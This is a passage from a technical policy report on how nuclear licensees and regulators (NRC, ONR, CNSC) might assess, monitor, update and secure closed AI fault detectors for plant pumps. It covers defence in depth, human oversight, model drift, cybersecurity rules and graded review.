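In the weld case, one AI component would separate clear images from those with defects, and another would decide which defects needed action. A radiographer would check every defect flagged for action but only a sample of the cleared images. The target was to detect 90 percent of the defects that needed action, with 95 percent confidence. The first sandbox had rejected numerical claims for AI, but this target is probably compatible with that position, because a detection rate on a set of test images is a much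 narrower claim than a failure rate in service.

The developers had trained and tested the weld models only on images with defects, so the tests couldn't show how often the AI would flag a sound weld. The participants knew about this limitation because the system was being developed in-house, whereas a vendor's sales sheet could give the detection rate and omit the limitation.

One of the waste tools would identify particular items for sorting. People had been doing this without miscategorizing any waste, while the AI detected about 80 percent of the items. A separate radiation detector would check the items the AI picked out, which, as described, would catch a wrong pick but not an item the AI had missed.

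The other waste tool would film drops of sludge to judge how runny it is, and had to get at least two out of every three drops right. If each result independently had a 90 percent chance of being right, the tool would meet this requirement about 97 percent of the time. In practice, the results may not be independent, because poor lighting or an unusual sludge could make all three wrong.

ONR found no fundamental reason why these uses would be incompatible with British regulation, but it based this on limited information, and a separate team would assess any real application. The short timescale also left suppliers less opportunity to join. ONR expected licensees to buy AI from contractors and warned that intellectual property could become a problem when licensees ask for evidence. It noted that the nuclear sector currently has limited skills to judge such products. It also wanted an AI system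 reassessed whenever it moves to a new use, although lessons from the first use could speed up the reassessment.

### What the buyer of a closed product could have answered

None of these exercises tested what happens when a developer refuses to answer. The answers below to the mock application's twelve questions give some idea of how a licensee would manage alone. They are for the pump detector and assume that the vendor provides only the manual and the sales sheet.

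| Reviewers' question | Could the plant answer it? |
|---|---|
| How did the developer divide the data for training, tuning and testing? | No |
| How well does the model perform on test data? | Only on the plant's own test cases |
| How did the developer verify the physics-based parts? | No, and the plant may not know whether there are any |
| How does accuracy vary with each input? | Partly, for conditions the plant has recorded |
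| What happens if a faulty sensor is removed? | Yes, by replaying recordings without it |
| What performance is good enough for deployment? | Yes, from how the plant will use the detector |
| Is the stated uncertainty calibrated? | For alarms, once mechanics have checked enough of them |
| Where should the detection threshold be? | Partly, because missed faults are hard to measure |
| How should the prior probabilities be set? | The plant may know its own fault rates, but not the mix in the vendor's data |
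| When does the model need recalibrating? | Partly, if the plant tracks its results |
| How does the tool fit in with maintenance procedures? | Yes |
| How does the tool decide that a sensor is faulty? | No, although tests can provide examples |

The plant does best on the questions about deployment, which the mock review's team considered especially important. A licensee therefore can't blame the vendor's secrecy if it cannot say how the detector fits in with its maintenance procedures. But the questions the plant cannot answer limit how far reviewers can trust its other answers. For example, good test results mean little if the vendor trained the detector on the same recordings.

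The NRC and ONR could find out how much this matters by repeating one of these exercises with a closed product. Sandia could review PRO-AID again with a new team that has only a manual, a sales sheet and a working copy, and compare that team's conclusions with the first review's. Argonne already has the full answers, so the comparison would show which of the missing answers would have changed the decision.

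## Limiting how much the plant depends on the tool

A licensee that can't show how often the pump detector fails can still control what happens when it fails. Nuclear engineers have long given reactors several cooling pumps because they assume that one will be out of action when the plant needs it. If a licensee treats AI the same way, it has to prove less about a model whose workings nobody can interpret, but more about alarms, valves and procedures that engineers understand.

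The main official statement of the approach is CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a set of principles from the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators. The three regulators wrote that no method yet existed for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. Twenty-nine successful tests can support a claim that the detector catches nine faults in ten, but only for faults like the ones tested. To calculate the probability of failure in service, the licensee would also have to know how often the plant will produce something unlike the tested faults, and how the detector will respond.

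The regulators therefore suggested that confidence may have to come from the architecture around the AI. They advised pairing the AI with the simplest possible technology to stop unknown failures from causing harm, and using conventional systems to limit its inputs and outputs. If every output those systems let through is safe, the licensee can rely on the wider system instead of the AI. They thought it would be very hard to justify using AI where a failure would be very serious and no conventional system could intervene. The paper is not a requirement or formal guidance in any of the three countries.

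ONR has since become somewhat more optimistic about the architecture, though not about the AI component. In April 2026, it reported that research had still found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but it saw signs that good architecture may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. In May, ONR (2026) added that an application's safety depends on its design and implementation.

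The other two regulators show less sign of changing their position. In November 2026 the NRC was still presenting the 2024 paper as its joint principles with Canada and Britain, and its newer work with France and Germany covers language processing for regulators' own use. All three regulators supported the RegLab exercise on real-time monitoring. According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants concluded that explainable AI is not enough for uses with high safety implications, and that defence in depth (several independent layers of protection) remains the foundation.

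### What each measure needs from the product

A closed product rules out some protective measures and barely affects others.

| Measure | What the licensee needs | Does a closed product prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | A product that works without a connection to plant controls | No |
| Outputs clipped to a safe range | A point between the product and the equipment where the plant can limit the signal | Only if the product controls the equipment directly |
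| Conventional monitor that can override | Sensor readings that do not pass through the product | No |
| Rejection of inputs outside the valid range | The range of conditions in the training data | Largely, unless the vendor discloses it |
| Monitoring of the model's internal state | Access to the model while it runs | Yes, unless the vendor builds it in |
| Existing alarm or periodic test as backup | Nothing | No |

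Keeping the pump detector advisory is the easiest measure, because the plant only has to leave it unconnected to the pump controls. A false alarm then takes up an engineer's time instead of stopping a healthy pump. But this doesn't help when the detector misses a fault, because it sends no message for anyone to review.

Advice can also affect safety indirectly, without the AI acting on any safety system. In an example from CNSC, ONR and NRC, an AI system analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown can trip the reactor, so the reactor's safety systems have to act more often than they should.

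Clipping, which means keeping an output within a fixed range, suits tools that produce a number. Suppose a later version of the pump package can adjust a pump's speed to reduce wear. The plant could put an ordinary controller between the package and the pump to keep the speed between 90 and 100 percent of normal. If the package's output were 40 percent, the controller would set the pump to 90. The licensee would have to show that every speed in that range is safe in all the conditions where the plant uses the tool. If the package adjusts two pumps, every combination of allowed speeds has to be safe too. The controller should also limit how fast the speed can change, because small amounts of sensor noise can make an AI's output swing back and forth.

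Adelard points out that safe limits do not by themselves justify using AI, since a random number generator behind the same limits would be just as safe. The licensee still has to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional controller. Clipping also does not help with the fault detector, because "healthy" is a permitted output even when it is wrong.

A conventional monitor can help there. It might raise an alarm whenever flow is too low for the pump's speed, whatever the detector reports. If the detector could stop a pump, an interlock could block the command unless another pump was already running. Such a monitor can't be right in every case, which is why the plant uses the AI. It would probably miss the early signs of a worn seal and react only once the pump's performance had dropped. The licensee has to show that this still leaves enough time to act.

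The pump package already has fixed alarm limits, but they are a poor backup for its detector. Both run on the same server and may use the same code to clean up the sensor readings. If the server freezes or that code hides a rising temperature, the plant loses both. An alarm wired separately to the control room doesn't depend on the server or the code.

### Where the monitors should step in

Adelard uses three regions to describe how monitors are arranged. The safe region covers the conditions in which the system remains safe, and the effective region covers the conditions in which the supplier has shown that the AI works. The operational envelope, which covers the conditions in which the plant intends to use the tool, should lie inside both. Monitors intervene when conditions leave the safe region or the effective region, and then the plant goes to a safe state or a person takes over the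 task.

For the pump detector, the safe region might cover all conditions in which a spare pump is available and the separate low-flow alarm works. The licensee can establish this region from its own drawings and safety analysis, but it needs the vendor's help to establish the effective region. Even inside the effective region, the detector may perform unevenly. A licensee with a closed product can therefore build a monitor that warns when missing a fault would become dangerous, but it can't dependably monitor whether the detector has become likely to miss one.

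Rejecting unsuitable inputs is an attempt to build that second kind of monitor. Some methods estimate whether a new input resembles the training data, but they may need the model's internal values or changes to the model itself. Adelard advises against relying heavily on these methods, even with full access to the model. A plant can instead accept the detector's results only in conditions where it has tested the detector. For example, staff could bring the pump to the same flow once a week and use only the readings taken then. This makes the tool more predictable, but it won't detect faults that develop between readings until the next reading.

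The plant also needs a plan for rejected inputs. If the detector gives no result for a month, somebody has to test the pump another way. After an accident, temperatures and flows may well be outside the accepted range, so the safety case should not rely on the detector then.

### Keeping the periodic test

An existing test is the most useful backup for a closed product, because it needs nothing from the vendor and its result does not depend on the model. The more often the test is repeated, the less the plant depends on the detector.

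Suppose a fault leaves a component cooling pump running normally but unable to deliver the higher flow needed after an accident. The fault occurs once in ten years on average, and a test every three months always finds it. On average, the fault goes unnoticed for half of those three months, so the pump is unfit for 0.1 × 0.25 / 2, or 1.25 percent of the time.

The licensee now wants to test every two years and rely on the detector in between. Let m be the share of these faults that the detector misses, and assume it reports the rest immediately and repairs take no time. The pump is then unfit for a fraction m × 0.1 × 2 / 2 = 0.1m of the time.

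| Arrangement | Detector misses 5% | Detector misses 30% | Detector misses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every three months, with detector | 0.06% | 0.4% | 1.25% |
| Test every two years, with detector | 0.5% | 3% | 10% |

The new arrangement matches the old one when the miss rate, m, is 12.5 percent. By the formula for statistical testing, the detector must catch 23 faults out of 23 to show with 95 percent confidence that its miss rate is lower. If the licensee keeps the three-month test, it doesn't need this evidence, because even a useless detector leaves the pump no worse off than before, as long as staff don't become less careful.

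A licensee could lengthen the interval in stages as it collects confirmed results. ONR similarly considers it prudent to start with stricter controls when an AI component's reliability is very uncertain, and to remove some later if experience shows they are unnecessary. There is pressure to relax the tests. According to the NRC's summary of its May 2026 meeting, Iyengar described how advanced condition monitoring could support a real-time programme for maintenance and in-service testing.

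### Is a human check enough?

Slider and Voelsing told the NRC that plants have people validate AI outputs and make the decisions. The protection this gives depends on how carefully those people keep checking.

Suppose the detector misses 5 percent of faults, and an engineer who reviews the pump readings catches 80 percent of those misses. Together they miss 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percent of faults. After two years in which the detector has almost always been right, the engineer only skims the readings and catches 30 percent of the misses. Together they now miss 0.05 × 0.70, or 3.5 percent of faults, although the software is the same.

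A more accurate detector could cause the plant to miss more faults. If a new version misses only 2 percent of faults, but the engineer's catch rate falls from 80 to 30 percent because the engineer relies on it more, the plant misses 1.4 percent instead of 1 percent. An engineer without the tool might miss far more, so the detector may still be worth having. But a claim of 1 percent in the safety case would be wrong, and nobody would know unless the plant measured the catch rate again.

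Even 80 percent may be too high at the start. The engineer has to notice a fault without being prompted, and the faults the detector misses are probably the faint ones that people also find hardest to spot. An engineer who catches 80 percent of all faults could easily catch only half of the ones the detector misses.

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews evidence on this problem. Stein, who works at the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation, wrote it for PSAM 18, a July 2026 conference on probabilistic safety. The paper mainly covers regulators who use AI to review documents, and most of its evidence comes from medicine and aviation.

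A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited by Stein, found that an accurate AI model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased model's advice made no statistically significant difference. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti found that trainee doctors interpreted heart traces correctly 57 percent of the time, but only 48 percent when software gave them deliberately wrong answers. In cockpit simulations by Mosier and colleagues, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, even though they had said they would not.

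These experiments mostly show people following wrong advice, as an engineer might after a false alarm. A missed fault is different because there is no advice to follow. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied this more directly and found that teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag. If two engineers checked independently and each caught 80 percent of the detector's misses, the plant would miss only 0.2 percent of faults, but the team result is a good reason not to claim that figure just because two people signed the form.

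Maintenance staff have more time than pilots, so Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, argued that human oversight should be easier in maintenance than in the control room. Bye also argued that maintenance can introduce hidden failures that affect safety. Stein accepts that slow work relieves some of the pressure but expects people to get used to a reliable tool over months or years. Neither Bye nor Stein had measurements of engineers who had used a pump detector for that long, so the fall to 30 percent is only an illustration.

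Some remedies take little effort. For important results, an engineer can write down a judgement of the pump before seeing the detector's output. Training also works better when people experience deliberate automation failures than when an instructor only warns them. Too little trust in the detector also needs attention, because engineers who receive many false alarms may start ignoring the real ones.

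Stein also recommends occasionally planting errors and recording how many the reviewers find. For the pump package, a supervisor could add a recorded seal fault to a copy of the trend display, without any message from the detector. Ten such trials would usually distinguish a careful engineer from a complacent one. An engineer who catches 80 percent of these faults would find at least six of the ten about 97 percent of the time, while one who catches 30 percent would do so about 5 percent of the time. The plant can run these trials without the vendor's help if it has suitable recordings and can display them.

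### When several tools fail together

A second AI tool used in place of a tired engineer helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. If two tools each miss 5 percent of faults and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.25 percent of faults. If both tools contain the same model and process the readings in the same way, the figure stays at 5 percent. Tools that share only a base model or some training records are likely to fall in between. For example, if the second tool misses 60 percent of the faults that the first one misses, together they miss 3 percent.

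Different brand names are therefore weak evidence that two tools will miss different faults. The licensee should ask both vendors where their models came from, and it can also run both products on the same recordings and compare the misses. With 200 recorded faults, each tool would miss about ten. If the misses were independent, the two lists would rarely have more than two faults in common, so six in common would be a clear warning that they aren't. The cause might be a shared model or faults that are hard for any tool, but either way the licensee can't multiply the two miss rates to estimate how often both tools would miss a fault. Most plants would need shared or simulated recordings for this comparison.

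The same problem can undermine a human check. If an engineer asks the vendor's chatbot whether the detector is right, and the chatbot and detector draw on the same fault records, a matching answer is not independent evidence. A separate pressure gauge would be a better check.

CNSC, ONR and NRC also noted that AI systems at several reactor sites could fail from a common cause. Suppose 40 plants buy pump detectors, and any newly developed detector has a 5 percent chance of being unable to recognise wear in a common type of seal. If each plant's detector were developed separately, about two of the 40 would have this weakness. If they all used the same model, there would be a 95 percent chance that no plant had it and a 5 percent chance that all 40 did.

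Each licensee faces a 5 percent chance in both cases, so a review of one plant would not reveal the difference. But 40 plants with the same weakness could all rush to test their pumps, and the country could have too few crews and spare seals. A shared model also has an advantage, because one plant's discovery can warn all the others if someone knows which plants use the model. The NRC's planned inventory of AI use would help more with this if it recorded the underlying model and version as well as the product's name.

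## Updates, hosted models and monitoring in service

A licensee that accepts version 6 of the pump package has evidence about version 6 only. Most of that evidence would still apply after a small update to ordinary software, but it may not after an update to a trained model, because retraining can change the output for any input. Adelard warns that the new errors may have no apparent connection to what the vendor changed. Adding 50 bearing records to a collection of 100,000 could make the model worse at detecting worn seals, and the licensee would have to repeat all its tests to find out.

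Acceptance can also lapse without a software change if a change at the plant alters the operating profile. For example, if a new pressure sensor smooths its signal more than the old one did, the readings stay within their usual limits, but the detector may have relied on the small fluctuations that the new sensor removes. Whoever approves the sensor needs to know that a trained model uses its readings, so the plant should list every trained model's inputs in its equipment records.

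### Who can change the model

| | Shipped model | Model retuned on plant data | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it change? | When the plant installs a new version | At each retuning | Whenever the supplier decides |
| What can the plant keep? | A working copy | A working copy of each tuned version | Only its own questions and the answers |
| How does the plant notice a change? | The file's digital fingerprint changes | The fingerprint changes | The supplier announces it, or the answers look different |
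| Do other plants' test results apply? | Yes, if the version and conditions match | Only partly | Only if the version and settings were the same |

A shipped model is the easiest to control, provided that the plant turns off automatic updates.

Retuning can hide a slow fault. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a pump's flow is 5 percent below the model's prediction, and wear reduces the flow by 1 percent of its original value each quarter. The alarm should come after five quarters. But if the vendor retunes the model every quarter on recent data, the prediction falls along with the flow, and the gap never grows much beyond 1 percent. After two years the flow has fallen by 8 percent without an alarm. To prevent this, the plant can also compare current readings with those taken just after the last overhaul. It should keep some recordings out of the retuning for use in later tests.

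The supplier of a hosted model can replace it overnight, change the instructions and filters around it, or withdraw it. Suppliers of large language models regularly retire old versions. Some let customers request a particular dated version, but the licensee has to trust the label because it can't take a fingerprint of a file on the supplier's computer. The licensee could send the same 50 questions every week and look for changes, but this is a weak check because language models often word their answers differently each time, and an update may change only the answers to questions outside that set.

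The vendor of a troubleshooting chatbot may rent its model from a third company. If that company gives 60 days' notice of changes, the vendor can't safely promise the plant 90 days' notice.

### Taking in a new version

The licensee first records exactly what it accepted: the model file, the alarm threshold, the sensors, and the code that cleans up their readings. Adelard wants the same control over the training data, test data and training process. Only the vendor can provide that, so the contract should require the vendor to keep records of all three for every version it sells.

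The contract should also require notice before each change, early enough for the plant to run its tests and in as much detail as the change history the licensee requested before buying. Security fixes should come separately from new models, so that a plant can fix a known weakness without having to install an untested detector.

When the new version arrives, the licensee reruns its test on recordings that the vendor has never seen. It should use a copy of the package with no outside connection, since some products send readings back to the vendor. If the new version fails, the licensee can tell the vendor how many faults of each type the software missed without handing over the recordings, which could otherwise end up in the next round of training. With a hosted model, the recordings are secret only until the first test, because every test case goes to the supplier's computers. The contract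 can forbid the supplier to keep the cases, but the licensee has little means of checking.

In this invented example, the vendor has retrained the detector with many more bearing records. The old version should analyse the same recordings as the new one, so that the licensee can compare the two case by case.

| Recordings | Number | Version 6 correct | Version 7 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy pump | 900 | 855 | 882 |
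| Bearing wear | 60 | 51 | 57 |
| Impeller damage | 25 | 21 | 24 |
| Worn seal | 15 | 14 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 941 | 971 |

From version 6 to version 7, overall accuracy rises from 94.1 to 97.1 percent, false alarms fall from 45 to 18, and the share of all faults found rises from 86 to 89 percent. But version 7 finds only 8 of the 15 worn seals, while version 6 found 14.

Comparing the two versions recording by recording gets more information from a sample of only fifteen. Version 7 missed six worn seals that version 6 had caught, and caught none that version 6 had missed. If the two versions were equally good at detecting worn seals, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and there would be a 1 in 64 chance of all six favouring version 6. The licensee has good reason to stay with version 6, or to install version 7 only if the licensee has another way to find worn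 seals.

If the results are good, the plant can run the new version alongside the old one for a few months before anyone acts on its messages. This trial quickly shows whether the new version raises too many false alarms at the plant, but it provides little evidence about missed faults because few faults will occur in that time.

The plant also needs a fallback in case an update causes problems. It should keep the old installation files and practise restoring the old version, since an update may convert the stored data into a form that version can't read. For a hosted model, the fallback may be a procedure for doing the work without the model.

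The last step is to decide whether the change needs a new regulatory assessment. A US licensee would screen the update under 50.59, and a British one would classify it under its own arrangements for modifications. If the package only gives early warnings and the periodic test continues, a written record of the comparison is probably enough. But if the NRC let the licensee drop the test partly because version 6 found 14 seals out of 15, version 7 would undermine the reason for that permission, and the licensee should go back to the NRC before installing it.

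Adelard warns that keeping a safety justification up to date may be feasible only for systems that rarely change. A buyer should therefore ask how often the vendor retrains its model. With monthly releases, a plant would have to test twelve versions a year, or skip most of them and eventually be left running a version the vendor no longer supports.

### Watching the detector in service

CNSC, ONR and NRC distinguish two ways a model can go out of date. Data drift occurs when the plant's data come to differ from the data the developer used, for example because the cooling water has become warmer. Model drift occurs when the model no longer describes the equipment correctly. For example, if the plant fits seals made of a new material that wears differently, the readings may stay in their usual range but mean something else.

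Software can watch for data drift without access to the model or its training data. It divides a reading into bands and compares the share of readings in each band now, pᵢ, with the share in the recordings on which the plant accepted the detector, qᵢ. One common measure is the population stability index:

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose 20 percent of the temperatures in the acceptance recordings were low, 60 percent medium and 20 percent high, and the shares are now 10, 50 and 40 percent. The population stability index is then about 0.23. Banks use this index to check credit-scoring models, and often treat 0.1 as a reason to look closer and 0.25 as a large shift. Those limits have no special meaning for pumps. High temperatures may also be normal in August, so the plant should compare data from the same season and set limits from its own records.

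The index checks one reading at a time, so it can miss a change in how flow and pressure relate. It also can't detect model drift, so for that the plant relies on what its mechanics find and on someone noticing that a new seal material might matter.

False alarms are easy to count. If the licensee has ten pumps and accepted one false alarm per pump per year, it should expect 2.5 per quarter. Seven or more in a quarter would happen by chance only about 1.4 percent of the time if the alarms are independent, so seven is a reasonable point to investigate. The chance of no false alarms in six months is less than 1 percent, so a gap that long also deserves attention. A sensor may have frozen, or somebody may have raised the threshold.

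Missed faults are much harder to count, because mechanics rarely open a pump that seems healthy. Inspecting a random sample gives only a rough estimate. Suppose a group of plants has 200 pumps that the detector rates as healthy, and mechanics open 20 of them at random and find one worn seal. Scaling up gives ten missed faults, but with 95 percent confidence the true number could be from one to nearly 50. The plants also have to agree beforehand how worn a seal must be to count as a fault, and estimate whether a worn seal was already that worn when the detector last rated the pump as healthy.

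The licensee should decide in advance what will make it stop relying on the detector. After two quiet years, people will be tempted to explain a bad result away. Reasonable triggers include:

- the fingerprint of the model or its settings does not match the accepted version
- the detector misses a fault that it was supposed always to catch
- the inputs move outside the tested range and stay there
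- the vendor reports a serious error or ends support
- somebody may have tampered with the model or its data

The rate of missed faults needs a trigger as well. If the plant can simply go back to its periodic test, two misses among the first five confirmed faults are enough to restore the test while engineers investigate. A detector that misses 1 fault in 10 would miss at least two of the five about 8 percent of the time. Waiting for a third miss would reduce that to less than 1 percent, but withdrawing the detector wrongly only means some extra work, while wrongly continuing to rely on it can leave a bad pump in place. The package can keep running during the investigation, as long as nobody relies on it.

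### Tampered models and data

CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that an attacker could change an AI system's behaviour by tampering with its training data. If the vendor retunes a model on plant records, an attacker could do this just by relabelling a failing pump's readings as healthy. The plant should therefore log every change to those records and limit who can edit them.

An attacker could also replace the model file. A fingerprint will reveal a replacement made after delivery, but not one made at the vendor's offices before the vendor calculated the fingerprint. Some common formats for model files can carry program code that runs when the software opens the file, so licensees can ask for a format that stores only numbers.

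Remote connections give intruders another way in. If a vendor logs in remotely to check the detector, someone who steals its password could log in too, and a package that sends readings to a hosted model has a permanent link to the outside.

### What the US cybersecurity rule covers

The main US rule is section 73.54 of the NRC's regulations, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* (eCFR). It requires licensees to protect digital systems associated with safety-related and important-to-safety functions, security and emergency preparedness, along with any support systems whose compromise would harm those functions. The rule covers attacks that damage the integrity or confidentiality of data and software or block access to them. Licensees need an NRC-approved plan and must evaluate changes to protected systems before making them.

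Whether this includes the pump package depends on its use. NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), a draft guide, describes two relevant decisions. In 2010 the Commission extended the rule to equipment on the power-generating side of the plant that has a connection to radiological safety, which would probably include the main feedwater pumps. In 2012 NRC staff corrected an industry guide that readers could have taken to exclude digital test and maintenance equipment for safety systems, although the rule covers such equipment. A package that replaces a periodic test of a component cooling pump would therefore be hard to leave out, even if the licensee had reasonably excluded the same package when it only gave early warnings. The Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned to narrow the rule's scope, but the NRC (2021) refused.

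Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one acceptable way to comply. NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023) announced the current version, Revision 1. The guide combines a set of security controls with a layered network. In the original version's network, data can flow out of the most protected layers, but a computer in a less protected layer can't start a connection to one in a more protected layer.

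This arrangement suits a shipped model fairly well, because the package can run inside the plant's network and staff can check each update before carrying it in. A hosted model can receive readings sent out of the plant, but its answers can't return the same way. They can still reach an engineer's office computer as advice. A licensee that wanted a hosted model to adjust a pump would have to argue for an inbound connection, which this design is meant to prevent.

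Even a hosted adviser raises problems if the licensee relies on it enough to bring it under 73.54. The supplier would decide many of the controls, such as who can log in and how quickly security holes are fixed. The duty to evaluate changes beforehand is the most difficult to meet. If the hosted model counts as part of the protected system, the licensee can't meet that duty when the supplier changes the model without notice. An outage or a withdrawn version leaves the engineer without the tool whether or not a cyberattack caused it, so the plant needs the same fallback.

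Confidentiality matters even for a chatbot that has no part in plant operations, because staff may upload drawings and procedures. Some security documents, which NRC calls safeguards information, can't be uploaded to an ordinary hosted chatbot at all. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule, explains that licensees may currently process this information only on standalone computers. The proposal would let them view it over a network, but only with measures that keep it off unapproved computers, so a hosted chatbot would still be unsuitable.

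The same proposal would lighten the cybersecurity requirements. A revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71 would remove about 19 percent of its controls and give licensees credit for good practices they already follow. The NRC would also drop the separate rule for reporting cyberattacks, under which no licensee has ever reported one, and use its ordinary safety and security reports instead. Its explanation of these changes doesn't mention AI or cloud services. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) lists the draft revision as released on 23 June, and in May the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gave 11 January 2027 as the date for the final rule.

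Clearer advice on hosted AI may take longer. NRC slides on cybersecurity inspections list cloud computing and AI under "Preparing for the Future". When the NRC sought a contractor to study AI's security risks, it wrote that AI in reactors "will potentially require new cybersecurity regulatory guidance", as Washington Technology reported. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program* concluded that the existing guidance lacks clarity.

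### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators had to deal with frequent AI updates before nuclear regulators did. In the United States, a company that sells an AI tool for reading medical scans normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change it significantly. Since 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the product. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

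Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, a plan for an AI product has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the company intends to make, such as retraining the model to work with another type of scanner. The second explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and sets the results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will limit the risks. The changes must keep the product within its intended use. If a new version fails the agreed tests, the company can't release it under the plan.

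The 2024 paper by the CNSC, ONR and NRC mentions a "pre-determined change control and notification process" for AI but doesn't describe one. The NRC's July 2026 proposal to approve programmes for checking analysis codes has a similar aim.

The FDA's scheme works because the applicant controls the model, so it knows what data it will add and can commit to a training method. A nuclear licensee that buys the pump package doesn't know the vendor's data or training method, and any promise about the vendor's retraining would depend entirely on the licensee's contract with the vendor.

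The licensee could still write the testing half of such a plan. It might propose to the regulator that it will accept a new version if the vendor gives 90 days' notice, the purpose and sensors stay the same, and the new version detects each listed fault at least as well as the old one on recordings the vendor has never seen. If an update met these conditions, the licensee could install it without another review. In the example above, version 7 would fail because it is worse at detecting worn seals, whatever its overall accuracy.

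Such a plan would be weaker than the FDA's because the regulator would not have judged how the vendor retrains the model. The plan would rely entirely on the tests, and few plants have enough recorded faults for them. The recordings would also become less useful with each version, as the vendor learned from the results. The plan would suit an early-warning tool, or a tool backed by a periodic test, better than a detector that has replaced the test.

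A vendor could supply the missing half by submitting its own plan to the NRC as a topical report, which would be the closest equivalent to the FDA's scheme. But the vendor would have to pay for the review and either follow the approved training method for all its customers or maintain a separate nuclear version.

For a hosted model, either kind of plan requires the supplier to keep the old version running while the licensee tests the new one. If the supplier switches all customers at once, the plant will be using the new version before testing begins.

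## How deep a review to require, worked through for one product

A full review of the pump package could easily cost more than the package itself. That would be a waste for a pump that fills a tank in the water-treatment building, but the same review might be too shallow for a pump that cools safety equipment. A graded approach matches the depth of review to the safety consequences of how the product is used. In February 2026 the NRC published a research report on applying this approach to condition monitoring, and Iyengar summarised the approach at the May 2026 meeting.

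### The NRC's four factors

The NRC's approach considers four things about a monitoring tool:

- how much the monitored equipment matters to safety
- whether the tool describes the equipment's state, diagnoses a fault or predicts one
- what could follow if the tool malfunctions or leads to an incorrect action
- whether the method is proven or novel

For a worn seal, a descriptive tool would report that the seal pressure has fallen, a diagnostic tool would identify the seal as the cause, and a predictive tool would estimate when the seal will fail. A mechanic can check the pressure with a gauge today but has to wait until the predicted date to check the failure estimate.

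A model that does one of these jobs well may do another badly. Godbole, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring*, used a plant simulator to train neural networks that estimate the rate of a coolant leak inside a reactor coolant pump. Networks trained on leaks of up to 5 gallons a minute, for early detection, were wrong by about 0.02 gallons a minute on average. Networks trained on leaks of up to 50 gallons a minute, to follow a leak as it grew, estimated large leaks well but some small ones poorly, because large leaks had dominated their training.

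Maturity is harder to judge than the words "proven" and "novel" suggest. According to NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026), Idaho National Laboratory has tested its fault-finding software on real plant data, including more than 1,000 sensor-hours from several utilities. At a plant that records 50 sensors, 1,000 sensor-hours is 20 hours of operation. A method can also be proven on one kind of equipment and untested on another. For example, in 2026 the NRC reviewed a topical report on monitoring electrical cables with conventional techniques. Licensees that use the report have to choose techniques that suit their cables' materials, then test whether the measurements track the cables' condition.

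### The four equipment categories

For the first factor, the NRC uses the categories in section 50.69 of its regulations, which dates from 2004. Older rules divide equipment mainly by whether it is safety-related, but some safety-related valves hardly affect the chance of an accident, and some other equipment affects it a good deal. Section 50.69 lets a plant sort equipment into four "risk-informed safety classes" (RISC), based on both whether it is classed as safety-related and how much it matters to safety.

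| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
|---|---|---|
| More important to safety | RISC-1: all existing requirements stay | RISC-2: existing requirements stay, and the plant checks that its upkeep supports what the risk model assumes |
| Less important to safety | RISC-3: many special requirements no longer apply, but the plant must have reasonable confidence that the equipment will work | RISC-4: mostly ordinary commercial practice |

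Engineers start from the plant's risk model. Under the industry guidance the NRC endorsed, a component is a candidate for the upper row if having it out of action would more than double the core damage frequency, or if its failure plays a part in more than 0.5 percent of the calculated core damage frequency. A panel of plant experts then considers what the model leaves out.

Adopting 50.69 is voluntary and requires a licence amendment, according to slides from the equipment supplier Mirion (2026). The NRC then lets the licensee apply the approved process to any system in the plant without another review.

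Federal Register (2004), the notice that created the rule, counts condition monitoring as part of "treatment", meaning whatever a plant does to keep equipment working. "Special treatment" is the part that the NRC specifies in more detail. The special treatment that no longer applies to RISC-3 equipment includes Appendix B, Part 21 and the inservice tests required by section 50.55a. A licensee could therefore replace the standard test of a RISC-3 pump with a programme built around the detector, without dedicating the software or asking the NRC. It would still have to inspect and test the pump periodically in some way. One part of the maintenance rule also still applies, and it requires the licensee to assess the risk before taking the pump out of service for maintenance.

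### How the factors combine

Iyengar's slides give no formula for combining the four factors. Averaging them would be a mistake, because a well-proven method would then offset a dangerous use. A simple risk calculation works better. Let f be how often the pump develops a serious fault, m the share of those faults that the detector misses, u the share of misses that nothing else catches in time, and C the chance that an uncaught fault leads to core damage. The yearly risk from uncaught faults is:

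f × m × u × C

The equipment category mostly reflects C, and the significance of a failure depends on both u and C. The tool's function and maturity affect both m and how well anyone can estimate it.

Suppose a serious fault occurs once in ten years, C is 1 in 10,000, and the periodic test catches 95 percent of the faults that the detector misses. Even if the detector misses every fault, the risk is 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, the same as before the plant bought the package. The licensee can calculate this without the vendor's files.

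If the licensee drops the test, u rises to 1 and the risk becomes m × 10⁻⁵ a year. To match the old risk, the detector can miss no more than 5 percent of faults. NRC guidance treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than 10⁻⁶ a year as very small, and by that standard the detector could miss up to 15 percent. Under either limit, the licensee now needs good evidence about m, much of which belongs to the vendor.

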